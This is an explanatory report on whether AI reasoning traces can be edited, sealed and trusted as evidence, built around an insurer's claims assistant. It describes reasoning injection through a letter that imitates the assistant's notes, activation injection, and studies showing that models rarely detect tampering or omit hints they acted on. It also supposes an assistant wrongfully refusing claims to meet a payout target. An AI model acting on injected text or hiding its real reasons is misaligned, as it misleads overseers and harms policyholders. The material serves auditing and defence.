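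The model may also write the deleted material again. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes experiments that remove a step from a trace and regenerate what follows until nothing similar reappears. Steps containing important plans were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. The paper also reports that a hint could gradually influence the reasoning without the model ever mentioning it, and that the influence persisted after the hint was deleted. To undo the effect of a planted instruction, an operator may therefore need to discard everything the model wrote after reading it. Stored copies are a further problem and have their own legal rules.

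Sometimes an operator wants one model to continue another's reasoning, perhaps to save money by giving part of the work to a cheaper model. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by switching models 30% of the way through an altered trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued from the smallest model's reasoning, and in 99.3% when it continued from its own. The smallest model recovered in 67.1% of cases with QwQ-32B's reasoning and 65.3% with its own. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it. An auditor would need to know where the switch happened, because otherwise the trace would seem to come from a single model.

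Finally, researchers have to edit traces to learn how their wording affects the answer. They can edit copies, so a ban on altering the original need not prevent this research.

### Editing in place, appending and branching

The handler can correct the date in entry two, add a message with the right date, or copy the history and correct the copy. Software developers call the last option branching. The original stays unchanged, and the assistant continues from the edited copy.

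| Method | What the model reads next | What it keeps | What it loses or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing in place | The corrected text | Correct work before the edit | The original wording, and any sign that someone intervened, unless a separate log keeps them |
| Appending a correction | The mistake, then the correction | The full history, including who corrected what | More tokens, and the model may repeat the mistake |
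| Branching | The corrected text, in a new copy | The original and the edited version | More storage, and someone must track which branch led to the decision |

Branching and editing in place have the same effect on the model's next step, because the model receives the same text either way. The advantages Choi and colleagues measured should therefore apply to branches too. Branching also keeps the evidence that an edit in place would destroy, so it is the better default for correcting mistakes. However, it is a poor way to remove bank details, because they remain in the original branch.

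Appending is the easiest method with a closed model, since operators can always send another message. Most commercial providers do not let customers edit a model's text and have the model continue from there, according to Choi and colleagues, and providers restrict changes to reasoning in particular. If the insurer used such a model, the handler could write, "Entry two gives the wrong date. The pipe burst on 12 January." The assistant would probably apply such a simple correction, and the history would show that the handler had made it.

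Conklin and North propose that each new branch record the edit, its author, the passage it changed and the exact context sent to the model. Their prototype can display reasoning but cannot yet run edited branches, and they have no user results so far. They note that a difference between two branches does not prove the edit caused it, because a model can give different answers to the same input. If the assistant refuses the claim in the original branch and pays it in the edited one, the handler would need to run both branches several times, as von Recum and colleagues did with their eight continuations, before concluding that the wrong date caused the refusal.

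## Whether models can tell their own reasoning from inserted text

The handler who changed "June" to "January" in entry two did not tell the assistant. If the assistant could recognise the change, it might distrust the new date and go back to the old one. The insurer and its regulator could also easily check for tampering by asking the assistant whether it had written the reasoning. Experiments so far suggest that its answer would often be wrong.

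### Six kinds of change

The fullest test on reasoning itself comes from Johns Hopkins University. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, gave four downloadable models reasoning traces and asked whether anyone had altered them. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The traces dealt with 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from MMLU-Pro (a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects) and 30 problems from a 2025 maths competition. Across their experiments, the researchers made six kinds of change:

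- inserting one irrelevant step, a sentence about the Amazon rainforest;
- removing one step;
- deleting the second half of the trace;
- paraphrasing one step;
- paraphrasing all the reasoning that the model received;
- replacing the trace with another model's reasoning about the same question.

Half of the traces in the detection tests were altered, so a model that guessed would be right about 50% of the time. The model was told that someone might or might not have changed its reasoning. In one version, it judged a finished trace. In the other, it received the first half of a trace, continued the reasoning and then reported whether the first half looked altered.

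Accuracy was only modestly above 50%, and often too close to it to rule out guessing. Even when traces had lost their second half, most results on the science and MMLU-Pro questions did not differ significantly from chance. Models that judged the trace while still reasoning usually did no better than models that judged it afterwards, and sometimes did worse. Accuracy tended to be highest on the maths competition, but with only 30 problems, accuracy below roughly 68% could still be due to guessing.

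Without the warning, detection stayed at chance. The models did not comment on traces that were missing half their text or that another model had written. An insurer's assistant would normally get no such warning.

*Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, an informal 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues, had already found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B seldom flagged edits to their reasoning about maths problems. According to Napa and colleagues' summary, the models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. If that pattern holds, a model would be more likely to comment on an edit that reversed the finding in entry two than on one that softened its wording.

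Napa and colleagues tested four models on MMLU-Pro and found no significant difference between how readily each noticed changes to its own traces and changes to another model's. A model that recognised its own way of reasoning should notice changes to its own traces more readily. On some of the other questions, DeepSeek was much better at spotting the rainforest sentence in traces it had not written. The researchers conclude that the models rely on a general ability to notice odd reasoning, not on special knowledge of their own reasoning.

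They also told the models what kind of change had been made and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models located the rainforest sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of traces, but their success rate for a deleted or paraphrased step was in the low single digits. The rare successes depended on visible irregularities. Kimi found one deletion because the trace covered answer options A to G and then skipped to I. It found one paraphrase because the step broke the sentence pattern used for every other option.

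The rainforest sentence was easier to detect because it was out of place. In a further test, the inserted step concerned the question but did not follow from the reasoning before it, and detection fell below 50% for every model. This harder test is closer to the insurer's case, because an employee who rewords entry two will write about pipes and policies.

### Closed models and inserted replies

Napa and colleagues suspect that the most capable closed models would do best, but could not test them because their interfaces do not let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, partly addressed this gap by inserting text into visible replies, which some interfaces allow.

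Researchers asked eight models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred tea or coffee, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer, let the model continue, and asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. Four of the eight models detected almost none of the insertions.

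Asking a more helpful question improved these results greatly. Under the best conditions, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions that imitated reasoning. But Wang and colleagues had no access to its hidden reasoning, so they placed the imitation in a visibly marked block inside the reply. The model rarely writes such a block when answering a casual question. In 97% of its explanations for these detections, it cited the unusual structure, a clue that an edit inside the real trace would not leave.

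In another test, the researchers replaced single replies in ordinary conversations. Several of the 14 models could identify the replacements well above chance when asked, but they almost never mentioned one when the user just asked them to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, ever did.

A model may still reject inserted text without saying so. In the trials with imitated reasoning, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer in about a quarter of cases while maintaining that all the text was its own. In another 11%, it identified the insertion and followed it anyway. Whether it disowned the text and whether it complied seemed to depend on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the insertion made Opus 4.5 much more likely to disown it but had no clear effect on compliance, which depended mostly on whether the text argued against its usual answer. The insurer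 therefore cannot assume that the assistant accepted the handler's correction just because it didn't object.

The opposite mistake, disowning text the model did write, would be just as damaging in a dispute. On transcripts of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 almost always denied authorship, even of most of its own successful work. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a sign that it had not written them. If a regulator asked the insurer's assistant whether it had written a disastrous refusal, a denial might reflect only the bad outcome or a quirk of the logging software.

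Models do somewhat better with stories. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had models alter parts of stories, then asked the model that wrote each story to find the altered part. Six leading models did so more often than chance, although accuracy varied widely across pairs of models. The result may not carry over to reasoning, because stories leave more room for a distinctive style than calculations or checks of policy dates do.

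### Changes that leave the text alone

Someone who runs a model on their own machines can also interfere without editing the text, by using software to alter the model's activations directly. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads. They represent the text so far and determine what the model writes next.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, injected topics into the activations of six fairly small downloadable models. Ou recorded a model's activations when it was about to write a haiku on one topic, such as quarks, and added part of them while the same model read a request for a haiku on another, such as a cellphone. When asked to quote the request, whose text had not changed, the models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems Ou could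 score reliably, 99% of the haikus were about the injected topic.

Warnings had little effect. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic, only 3% of the haikus were about that topic alone. The reasoning often attributed the conflict to a mistake or change of mind by the user.

This is a different problem from an edited trace, and the results don't show how well models notice changed words. But any check that covers only text would miss this kind of interference. If someone did this to the insurer's model, the claim form would match its fingerprint, and so would the trace, since the model did write it. Ou argues that a person or program monitoring the model can notice only by comparing the output with the original request. The log would need to contain that request.

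Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found more awareness in larger downloadable models. Those models could detect that something had interfered with their activations, but they could not reliably identify the concept the researchers had injected and tended to name common, concrete ones instead. The two studies need not conflict, because they used different models and tasks. Even with the more favourable result, an auditor would get only a vague warning that something had changed, and no reliable account of what.

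### How models infer who is speaking

Chat systems label each passage in a model's context as operator instructions, user messages, tool results, the model's reasoning, or its replies. The labels are supposed to determine how much authority each passage has. A model should generally follow a user's request, treat a web page as information, and build on its own reasoning.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking more from a passage's style than from its label. The effects of style and label are hard to separate in real conversations because the two nearly always agree; text labelled as reasoning, for example, also reads like reasoning.

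To separate them, Ye and colleagues took ordinary passages from the web and placed each one under all five labels in turn. They recorded the model's activations and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could learn only how the label changed the activations. It could then estimate how strongly the model's activations on new text resembled those produced by each label.

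The researchers first tried the probe on a correctly labelled conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the model's replies. After they removed every label, the figure for the reasoning was 83%. They then labelled the entire conversation as the user's, and the figure was 85%, while the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

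A similar test on 200 real conversations with four models had the same result. Text written by users but labelled as tool output still scored between 76% and 88% as user text. Labels have some effect, because otherwise the probe could not have learned anything from the web passages, but style has a stronger effect when the two disagree.

Ye and colleagues also found that outside text resembling a model's reasoning can lead models to carry out requests they would otherwise refuse, and that this happens more often when the probe classifies the text as reasoning. They probed only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so larger models may represent roles more distinctly. A probe also measures how similar activation patterns are, which is weaker evidence than a full account of how the model uses them.

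The finding fits the detection studies. A paraphrase passes because it sounds like reasoning about an exam question, unlike a sentence about the rainforest, which stands out. Wang and colleagues likewise found that Opus 4.5 flagged fewer insertions when the writer of the insertions had imitated examples of the model's own replies.

### Checking provenance outside the model

These studies suggest that a model judges a text's provenance (where it came from and who has changed it since) from clues in the text. Anyone who can edit the text controls those clues, so a careful editor can avoid leaving any that reveal the change.

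Better models will probably find more clues, but what they can find is limited because a model that receives the same context performs essentially the same computation whoever wrote it. It can estimate how likely it would have been to write a sentence, but not confirm that it did. The assistant's own "June" contradicted the claim form, while the handler's "January" matched it. A model that looked for oddities could easily attribute its own mistake to someone else and the handler's edit to itself.

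The software that runs the model is better placed than the model to detect inserted text, because it receives each token directly from the model. It can fingerprint the text as it arrives, and a checker can later use the fingerprint to detect a change without relying on the model. Some providers use signatures or encryption to build this kind of check into the reasoning they return to operators. If the insurer runs the model itself, someone outside the insurer has to hold the fingerprints, as with any log.

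Developers could instead train models to distrust anything that looks like inserted reasoning. Ye and colleagues object that a model that cannot tell whose reasoning it is reading would have to distrust its own as well. It would then gain less from reasoning, and its trace would be a poorer guide to its later actions. This objection applies to suspicion about authorship, not to checking the content. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested mostly recovered from altered steps, and they did not need to know who wrote a step to find that it was wrong. Similarly, it is useful for an assistant to compare entry two with the claim form whether or not anyone has edited the entry.

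Some researchers would prefer that models not notice edits. Safety tests often place a model in the middle of a misbehaving conversation that it did not write, to see whether it continues misbehaving. If the model recognises the set-up, it may behave better than it would in real use, and developers may overestimate how safe it is. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well a model recognises inserted text before relying on such tests. An outside check lets auditors establish who wrote a trace without needing the model to notice edits.

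An outside check cannot distinguish a helpful edit from a harmful one, so it would reject the handler's correction as well as a forgery. The insurer could fingerprint the correction separately under the handler's name, so that the check confirms two authors instead of rejecting the whole trace.

### A letter that imitates reasoning

Reasoning injection means putting text in a model's context so that the model treats it as its own reasoning. One way is to alter the trace, which an outside check can detect. Another, which doesn't require altering the trace, is to put imitation reasoning elsewhere in the context, such as in a document the model has been asked to read.

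Suppose the policyholder attaches a letter to the claim. Most of it describes the damage, but one passage resembles an assistant's working notes and concludes that the policy covers the loss. The assistant reads the letter in entry one. In entry two, it treats that conclusion as one it had already reached and approves the claim without looking up the policy.

Someone who asked a chatbot for help with the letter might innocently have pasted in the chatbot's reasoning along with the draft. This could affect the assistant in the same way as a deliberate trick.

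As with the hidden line in the plumber's report, the trace would be intact and would pass every check. The letter would pass too, because it is exactly what the policyholder sent. Sealing the trace keeps the insurer's staff, or an intruder in its systems, from planting reasoning there, but it has no effect on documents that arrive through normal channels. Reasoning injection is therefore a good reason to protect the trace from alteration, but doing so solves only part of the problem.

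An auditor might still discover what happened if the log contains the full letter and shows that the assistant read it before writing entry two. A log that kept only the reasoning would make the approval look like the assistant's own error. Ye and colleagues raise the possibility of detecting the problem earlier, by comparing the role a probe measures with the text's actual role and flagging a mismatch before the model responds. That would require access to the model's activations, which the insurer would not have with a closed model.

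The insurer's software, however, can identify where the letter came from, because it placed the letter in the context. It could use that information in a rule outside the model, for example by blocking any payment until it has checked in the policy database that the policy was in force on the date of the damage. The letter's wording would not affect this rule, though it could still influence any judgement the insurer leaves to the model.

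## How AI providers seal reasoning traces

If the insurer had used a closed model, the claims handler could not have corrected the date in entry two, because the provider would have returned only encrypted reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all encrypt reasoning, but they check different things when an operator sends it back.

### How Anthropic returns reasoning

Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on Claude. Between entry two and the refusal, five things happen:

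1. Claude reasons about the claim and asks the insurer's software to look up the policy.
2. Anthropic's servers encrypt the full reasoning and return it in a "thinking block", along with the lookup request.
3. If the insurer has asked for a summary, which a different model writes, it arrives in the same block. Otherwise the block contains no readable text.
4. The insurer's software looks up the policy and sends the whole history back, including the thinking block.
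5. Anthropic's servers check the block, decrypt it and put the original reasoning back into Claude's context. Claude then writes the refusal.

The last step doesn't use the readable part of the block. If the block arrived without a summary and the insurer's software writes one into the empty field, Anthropic ignores it. If the block contained a summary and the software sends back a reworded one, the request can fail with an error that thinking blocks "cannot be modified", according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. A damaged or missing signature produces a different error. None of these checks covers the copy of the summary in the insurer's log, because the insurer never sends that copy to Anthropic.

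According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), documentation from AWS, a cloud company that sells access to Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning in readable form, with separate blocks for redacted passages. The Claude 4 models, released later in 2025, instead returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Their signatures were also much longer, presumably because they now had to hold the reasoning itself.

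Anthropic told developers in 2025 that both generations of its models returned responses in the same format. The same field therefore held the model's own words for one generation and another model's summary for the other. A regulator comparing two of the insurer's logs from that year would need to know which model produced each.

### Tying reasoning to the conversation before it

Until August 2026, an operator could leave a thinking block intact and edit the messages around it. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* announces a check that prevents this. An operator must now return a block with the same instructions, tool list and earlier messages that produced it. On some models, a block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked account, such as another in the same organisation.

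| Rule | Models | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier history must match | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All |
| Earlier history must match | Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |
| Reasoning works only in the account that created it, or a linked one | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | All |

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, lists Mythos 5.1 among the models with the history check. Operators with older accounts can turn it on for a request by specifying what should happen if the check fails.

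By default, the API rejects the whole request with an error. The operator can instead set it to drop the reasoning that failed. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists what was dropped. The API always drops reasoning from an unlinked account instead of returning an error.

To see how the history check works, suppose a policyholder reports a burst pipe. Claude reasons about this (block 1) and asks for the date. The policyholder types "12 June" by mistake. Claude reasons again (block 2) and replies that the policy had expired by then. When the policyholder points out the mistake, an employee changes "June" to "January" in the policyholder's second message, and the software sends the history back.

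| Reasoning | What came before it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Instructions, tools, first message | Passes |
| Block 2 | All of that, plus block 1, Claude's question and the second message | Fails |

Block 1 passes because nothing before it has changed. If the insurer has chosen to drop failed reasoning, Claude continues with block 1 and all the visible messages. Its reply that the policy had expired now follows a message giving a date when the policy was in force, and Claude no longer has the reasoning that would explain the mismatch.

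Both blocks would have failed if the employee had changed the insurer's instructions to the assistant. The employee could have added a new message with the right date and left the second message alone, and both blocks would have passed. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers to "keep the history append-only". Operators can still branch a conversation, but a branch that starts from an edited message loses all the reasoning after that point.

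This rule restricts operators more than it restricts Anthropic. The company's server-side tools for summarising or trimming conversations never trigger the check, so a history can pass even though Claude received a shortened version.

Reasoning is also tied to the model that produced it. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so the API drops it when an operator switches from Fable to Opus. If the operator keeps the reasoning blocks and later switches back, Anthropic makes the reasoning available again.

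### What Google and OpenAI check

Google calls its encrypted reasoning a "thought signature". Google Cloud compares it to a saved game because it lets Gemini resume its reasoning after pausing to use a tool.

Google's Gemini API documentation describes a narrow check for Gemini 3 models. At each step where the model requests tools, the software must send back the first request with its signature, or the API returns an error. The check covers only the current turn, which begins with the user's latest ordinary message. If the insurer's software lost the signature on the policy lookup, the API would reject the request while Gemini was still handling the claim, but not after the policyholder had sent another message. Signatures on ordinary text are optional, although omitting them can make the answers worse.

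Google also publishes two placeholder values that operators can send instead of a signature to skip the check. They are meant for cases such as moving a conversation from another company's model, and Google discourages their use because they reduce performance. An insurer could use one to add a policy lookup that Gemini never requested. Google's documentation doesn't describe checking a signature against the messages before it, so an accepted signature is not evidence that the rest of the history is genuine.

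OpenAI's version is closer to Anthropic's. Its API returns encrypted "reasoning items" when the operator, rather than OpenAI, stores the conversation. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops a reasoning item if the operator has inserted or edited anything before it. The API also drops reasoning when the operator:

- switches to another family of models, or to a less capable model in the same family;
- sends it from another organisation;
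- changes the identifier that says which end user the request is for (also starting with GPT-6.2).

The response gives the reason for each removal.

An exception that matters for audit is that OpenAI does not drop reasoning just because a whole item before it was deleted, as long as the remaining items are unedited. OpenAI would drop the later reasoning if the insurer changed one word of the policyholder's second message, but might keep it if the insurer deleted the entire message. Anthropic treats both the edit and the deletion as changes.

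| What the operator does | Anthropic, where the history check applies | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 and later | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a message before the reasoning | Error, or drops the reasoning | Drops the reasoning | No check described |
| Deletes a whole message before the reasoning | Error, or drops the reasoning | Can keep the reasoning | No check described |
| Sends reasoning from an unrelated account | Drops it on four models | Drops it | No check described |
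| Omits reasoning while the model is using a tool | Can cause an error | No error described | Error if the required signature is missing |

All three companies encrypt the reasoning, yet an auditor could draw different conclusions from an accepted request at each one.

### Models that operators run themselves

When an operator runs an open-weight (downloadable) model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, the provider has no part in the exchange. According to the forum thread *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, passes gpt-oss's earlier reasoning back in an ordinary text field, and vLLM's developers had to fix a bug that wrongly discarded some of this reasoning.

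An insurer running gpt-oss could therefore correct entry two before the refusal or write a new entry afterwards, and no outside company would hold a key or check the trace when it was sent back to the model.

With an open model, the regulator is better off in one way, because the insurer can hand over the whole trace in plain language. A closed model's reasoning is sealed, so the insurer cannot rewrite it and the regulator cannot read it.

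### Why providers seal reasoning

Anthropic's main stated reason for preserved thinking is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distils them without permission. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it contains the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer.

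Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards that Anthropic's own models have. Besides this safety concern, the company has an obvious commercial interest in keeping Claude's reasoning from competitors.

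Encryption alone did not prevent this copying. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, the programmer Willison (2026) described research that recovered hidden reasoning from all three providers because their encrypted blocks still worked in other sessions, for other users and with other models. According to Anthropic, editing the conversation before a block could also lead Claude to reveal the reasoning inside. The history check is meant to stop that, so it also covers messages that contain no reasoning. OpenAI likewise describes its removal rules as safeguards against distillation.

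Anthropic also mentions privacy. Reasoning can contain private information that nobody notices in a transcript because the reasoning is encrypted. If the insurer accidentally published a transcript, tying the reasoning to the insurer's account would make it harder for a stranger to extract a policyholder's details.

Finally, sealing lets an operator carry the reasoning between requests, so that Claude or Gemini can continue a task after using a tool. An unchanged history also takes less computation to process, because the provider can reuse work from earlier requests. These companies do not list helping outside auditors among their purposes for sealing.

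### What sealing costs operators

Operators had good reasons to edit histories, and some now have to rewrite their software. Anthropic expects the most common problem to be software that summarises old messages to save space. Programs that insert temporary reminders or change the available tools during a conversation can also fail the check. The company offers replacements, some of which were still in testing when it introduced the rule.

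Dropping the affected reasoning avoids the errors, but Claude may then have to redo it. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase how much text Claude produces, which the operator pays for, and recommends dropping reasoning only as a temporary measure.

Removing sensitive material also costs more. If the policyholder's bank details appeared in an early message, Anthropic tells the insurer to remove every thinking block after that point as well, since the reasoning may repeat them. (The duty to delete personal data raises further questions about stored copies.)

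On 23 January 2026, Anthropic's signature check rejected genuine thinking blocks, so even operators who had edited nothing lost access to reasoning. The incident report, *Elevated errors* (2026), advised customers not to mix requests between Anthropic's own API and the versions of Claude hosted by Amazon and Google, each of which worked on its own. Anthropic announced a fix about two and a half hours after identifying the problem, but warned that responses from the first eight hours of that day might still cause errors if a customer later sent them to a different platform.

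A similar problem affected OpenAI's models in February. LiteLLM is a program that distributes requests across several accounts so that none reaches its usage limit. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Incident Report*, explain that first requests worked, but follow-up requests failed when LiteLLM sent them to an account in a different organisation from the one that had created the reasoning. Failures were more frequent for customers who used more accounts. The developers solved the problem by labelling each encrypted item with its origin, then removing the label before returning the item to OpenAI. Their first fix missed responses that arrived piece by piece, so they issued another in March.

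Individual users ran into the same restriction. In a forum thread called *Codex App*, a user who had reached a usage limit in OpenAI's programming assistant switched accounts and could no longer continue the session. Pasting the old conversation into a new session lost some of the content. Another user replied that the only way to continue was to delete the reasoning from the local files.

Classmethod (2026), a technology company, investigated an assistant that stopped responding from the tenth turn of a conversation without showing an error. The software had trimmed old tool requests from the history, which left several blocks of reasoning next to each other, and the API rejected that arrangement.

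If a regulator learned that entry two had failed a signature check, it could not conclude that the insurer had tampered with the entry. The cause might be a fault at the provider, a request sent through the wrong account, or a routine attempt to save space.

### What an outside auditor can check

The insurer in the policyholder's dispute can neither reword the reasoning in a sealed trace nor forge a replacement. But to use the trace as evidence, the regulator would have to read it, verify it, or at least match it to the summary in the insurer's log.

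A regulator cannot read a sealed reasoning trace without the provider's key, and no setting in Anthropic's API returns the original. The regulator also cannot rely on asking Claude to repeat its reasoning, because the API may refuse such requests. Anthropic could presumably decrypt a block for an investigation, but sealing does not oblige it to do so.

The regulator also cannot verify the trace without the provider. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's "signature", because the company tells developers not to interpret the field and checks it on its own servers. The sealed trace is therefore tamper-evident only to Anthropic, and the regulator has to trust the result. The seal would not help if the regulator suspected Anthropic of changing the reasoning, because Anthropic holds the key.

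With Anthropic's cooperation, the regulator could in principle send the API the history that the insurer handed over and see whether the reasoning passes. On Claude Opus 5.5, a new account should be enough, because the history check applies to new accounts and reasoning from this model is not tied to the account that created it. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API would drop the reasoning unless the request came from the insurer's account or a linked one.

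This test could expose an insurer that left the reasoning unchanged but edited the claim form to say that a pipe had leaked for months, rather than burst overnight. Anthropic's error message usually identifies what has changed, so the regulator might even learn from it that the claim form was edited.

Passing the test would still leave several possibilities open:

- The insurer could have reworded the refusal, because the check covers only what came before each block of reasoning. A change to the last reply would go unnoticed.
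- The insurer could have run the claim ten times and handed over the run with the most convincing reasoning. Every block in it would be genuine, even if a different run had decided the claim.
- Claude might not have received the reasoning when it wrote the refusal. If the API had dropped entry two from that request, the response would have said so, but the regulator would know only if the insurer had kept that part of the response.

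OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, recommends recording these reports of dropped reasoning so that developers can find where their own software edits the history. The records would also help a regulator if the insurer could not remove unfavorable ones.

The seal helps least in checking whether the summary matches the original reasoning, although the summary is the only version the regulator can read. Comparing the two would require the original text, which only the provider can recover. Anthropic's API may reject a summary that the insurer has reworded and sent back, but a rejection shows at most that the wording has changed since Anthropic returned it, not that the original summary was accurate. If the insurer had never requested a summary, it could invent one, put it in the empty field and send it back without causing an error.

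The provider's billing records give a rough idea of how much a summary leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for the full reasoning, and OpenAI reports exactly how many reasoning tokens the model used. If a model used 4,000 reasoning tokens and the summary is 60 words long, the regulator can tell that the summary leaves out a great deal, but not whether it leaves out a doubt about the date of the damage.

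The regulator might even mistake a progress note for a summary of reasoning. Several recent Claude models write short progress notes between tool requests for people watching them work. When an operator turns on full summaries, the text of these notes looks the same as a summary of reasoning. The sentence that the insurer filed as the assistant's reasoning could therefore come from one of these notes.

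Providers could make summaries more useful as evidence, without revealing the full reasoning, by signing each summary together with a fingerprint of the sealed reasoning. If anyone could verify the signature, the regulator could confirm that the insurer had not reworded the summary. A publicly checkable log could also make it harder to hide other runs of the same claim. To check whether the summary was accurate, the regulator would still need the provider to decrypt the reasoning, or an independent inspector with permission to read it.

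## What an altered trace is still worth as evidence

Suppose the regulator can read everything the assistant wrote before refusing a claim, either because the provider decrypts the reasoning or because the insurer runs a downloadable model. How much that text should change the regulator's view of the refusal depends on whether anyone could have edited it and how often the model writes down the reasons it acts on.

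### What a clean trace tells a regulator

The regulator suspects that the assistant refuses some valid claims to save the insurer money. In this invented example, one refusal in ten is wrongful. The sentence "Refusing this would help with the monthly payout target" appears in the reasoning behind 60% of wrongful refusals and 2% of proper ones. In those proper refusals, the policy had expired and the target made no difference.

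Out of 1,000 refusals, 100 are wrongful and 900 are proper. If nobody edits the traces, the sentence appears in 60 of the wrongful refusals and 18 of the proper ones, which leaves 40 wrongful and 882 proper refusals with clean traces. A clean trace therefore lowers the chance that a refusal is wrongful from 10% to 40/922, or about 4.3%. Finding the sentence raises it to 60/78, or about 77%.

Now suppose the insurer deletes the sentence from 90% of the 60 wrongful-refusal traces that contain it. That makes 54 more traces clean, so 94 of the 976 clean traces now come from wrongful refusals. A clean trace then lowers the chance of wrongdoing only to about 9.6%.

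| | With the sentence | Clean | Chance of wrongdoing if the trace is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits | 60 wrongful, 18 proper | 40 wrongful, 882 proper | 4.3% |
| The insurer deletes the sentence in 90% of wrongful cases | 6 wrongful, 18 proper | 94 wrongful, 882 proper | 9.6% |

The deletions also make the surviving sentences weaker evidence. Only 6 of the remaining 24 come from wrongful refusals, so finding one now raises the chance of wrongdoing to 25% instead of 77%. This assumes that the insurer's staff know which refusals were wrongful and leave the other traces alone. If they deleted the sentence from nine in ten traces without checking which refusals were wrongful, a surviving sentence would be as strong evidence as before, but the regulator would still learn almost nothing from a clean trace.

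Honest insurers suffer too. Suppose the regulator believes that half of all insurers delete the sentence in this way, but cannot tell which half. On average, 27 of the 60 telltale sentences disappear, and a clean trace lowers the chance of wrongdoing to 67/949, or about 7.1%. An insurer that has never touched its logs gets the same 7.1%, although its traces deserve 4.3%. Even if only one insurer in five edits, the figure is 5.4%. (These figures assume that insurers who edit make wrongful refusals no more often than the others.)

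An honest insurer would have a reason to pay for a tamper-evident log, because the log would let it distinguish itself from the rest. As more honest insurers adopt logs, those without one also come under pressure, because their clean traces become weaker evidence. Suppose five of ten insurers edit their traces, and four of the five honest ones adopt tamper-evident logs. Five of the six insurers without logs are then editors, so a clean trace from the last honest insurer lowers the chance only to about 8.8%.

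An authentic trace can be just as uninformative if the model tends to leave out its real reasons. If the assistant wrote the telltale sentence in only 6% of wrongful refusals, the regulator would see the numbers in the table's second row even if nobody had edited the traces. An integrity check would not solve this problem, because it can rule out deletion but cannot make the model mention the payout target. Researchers can test how often a model omits its reasons, but no test of the model can show how often an insurer deletes sentences. An editor can also add false reassurance, such as "I checked the policy and it had expired."

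### How often models leave out the real reason

Researchers often measure faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should acknowledge this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a regulator should not assume that a long explanation is candid.

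Young's own test covered 12 downloadable models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. One kind of hint, which only reordered the answers, changed the models' choices too rarely to be useful. The other five changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly more faithful.

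Young scored the same cases by a second method, which searched for revealing phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. This method gave an overall figure of 82.6%, and the two methods disagreed widely on some hints.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
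| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data listed this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

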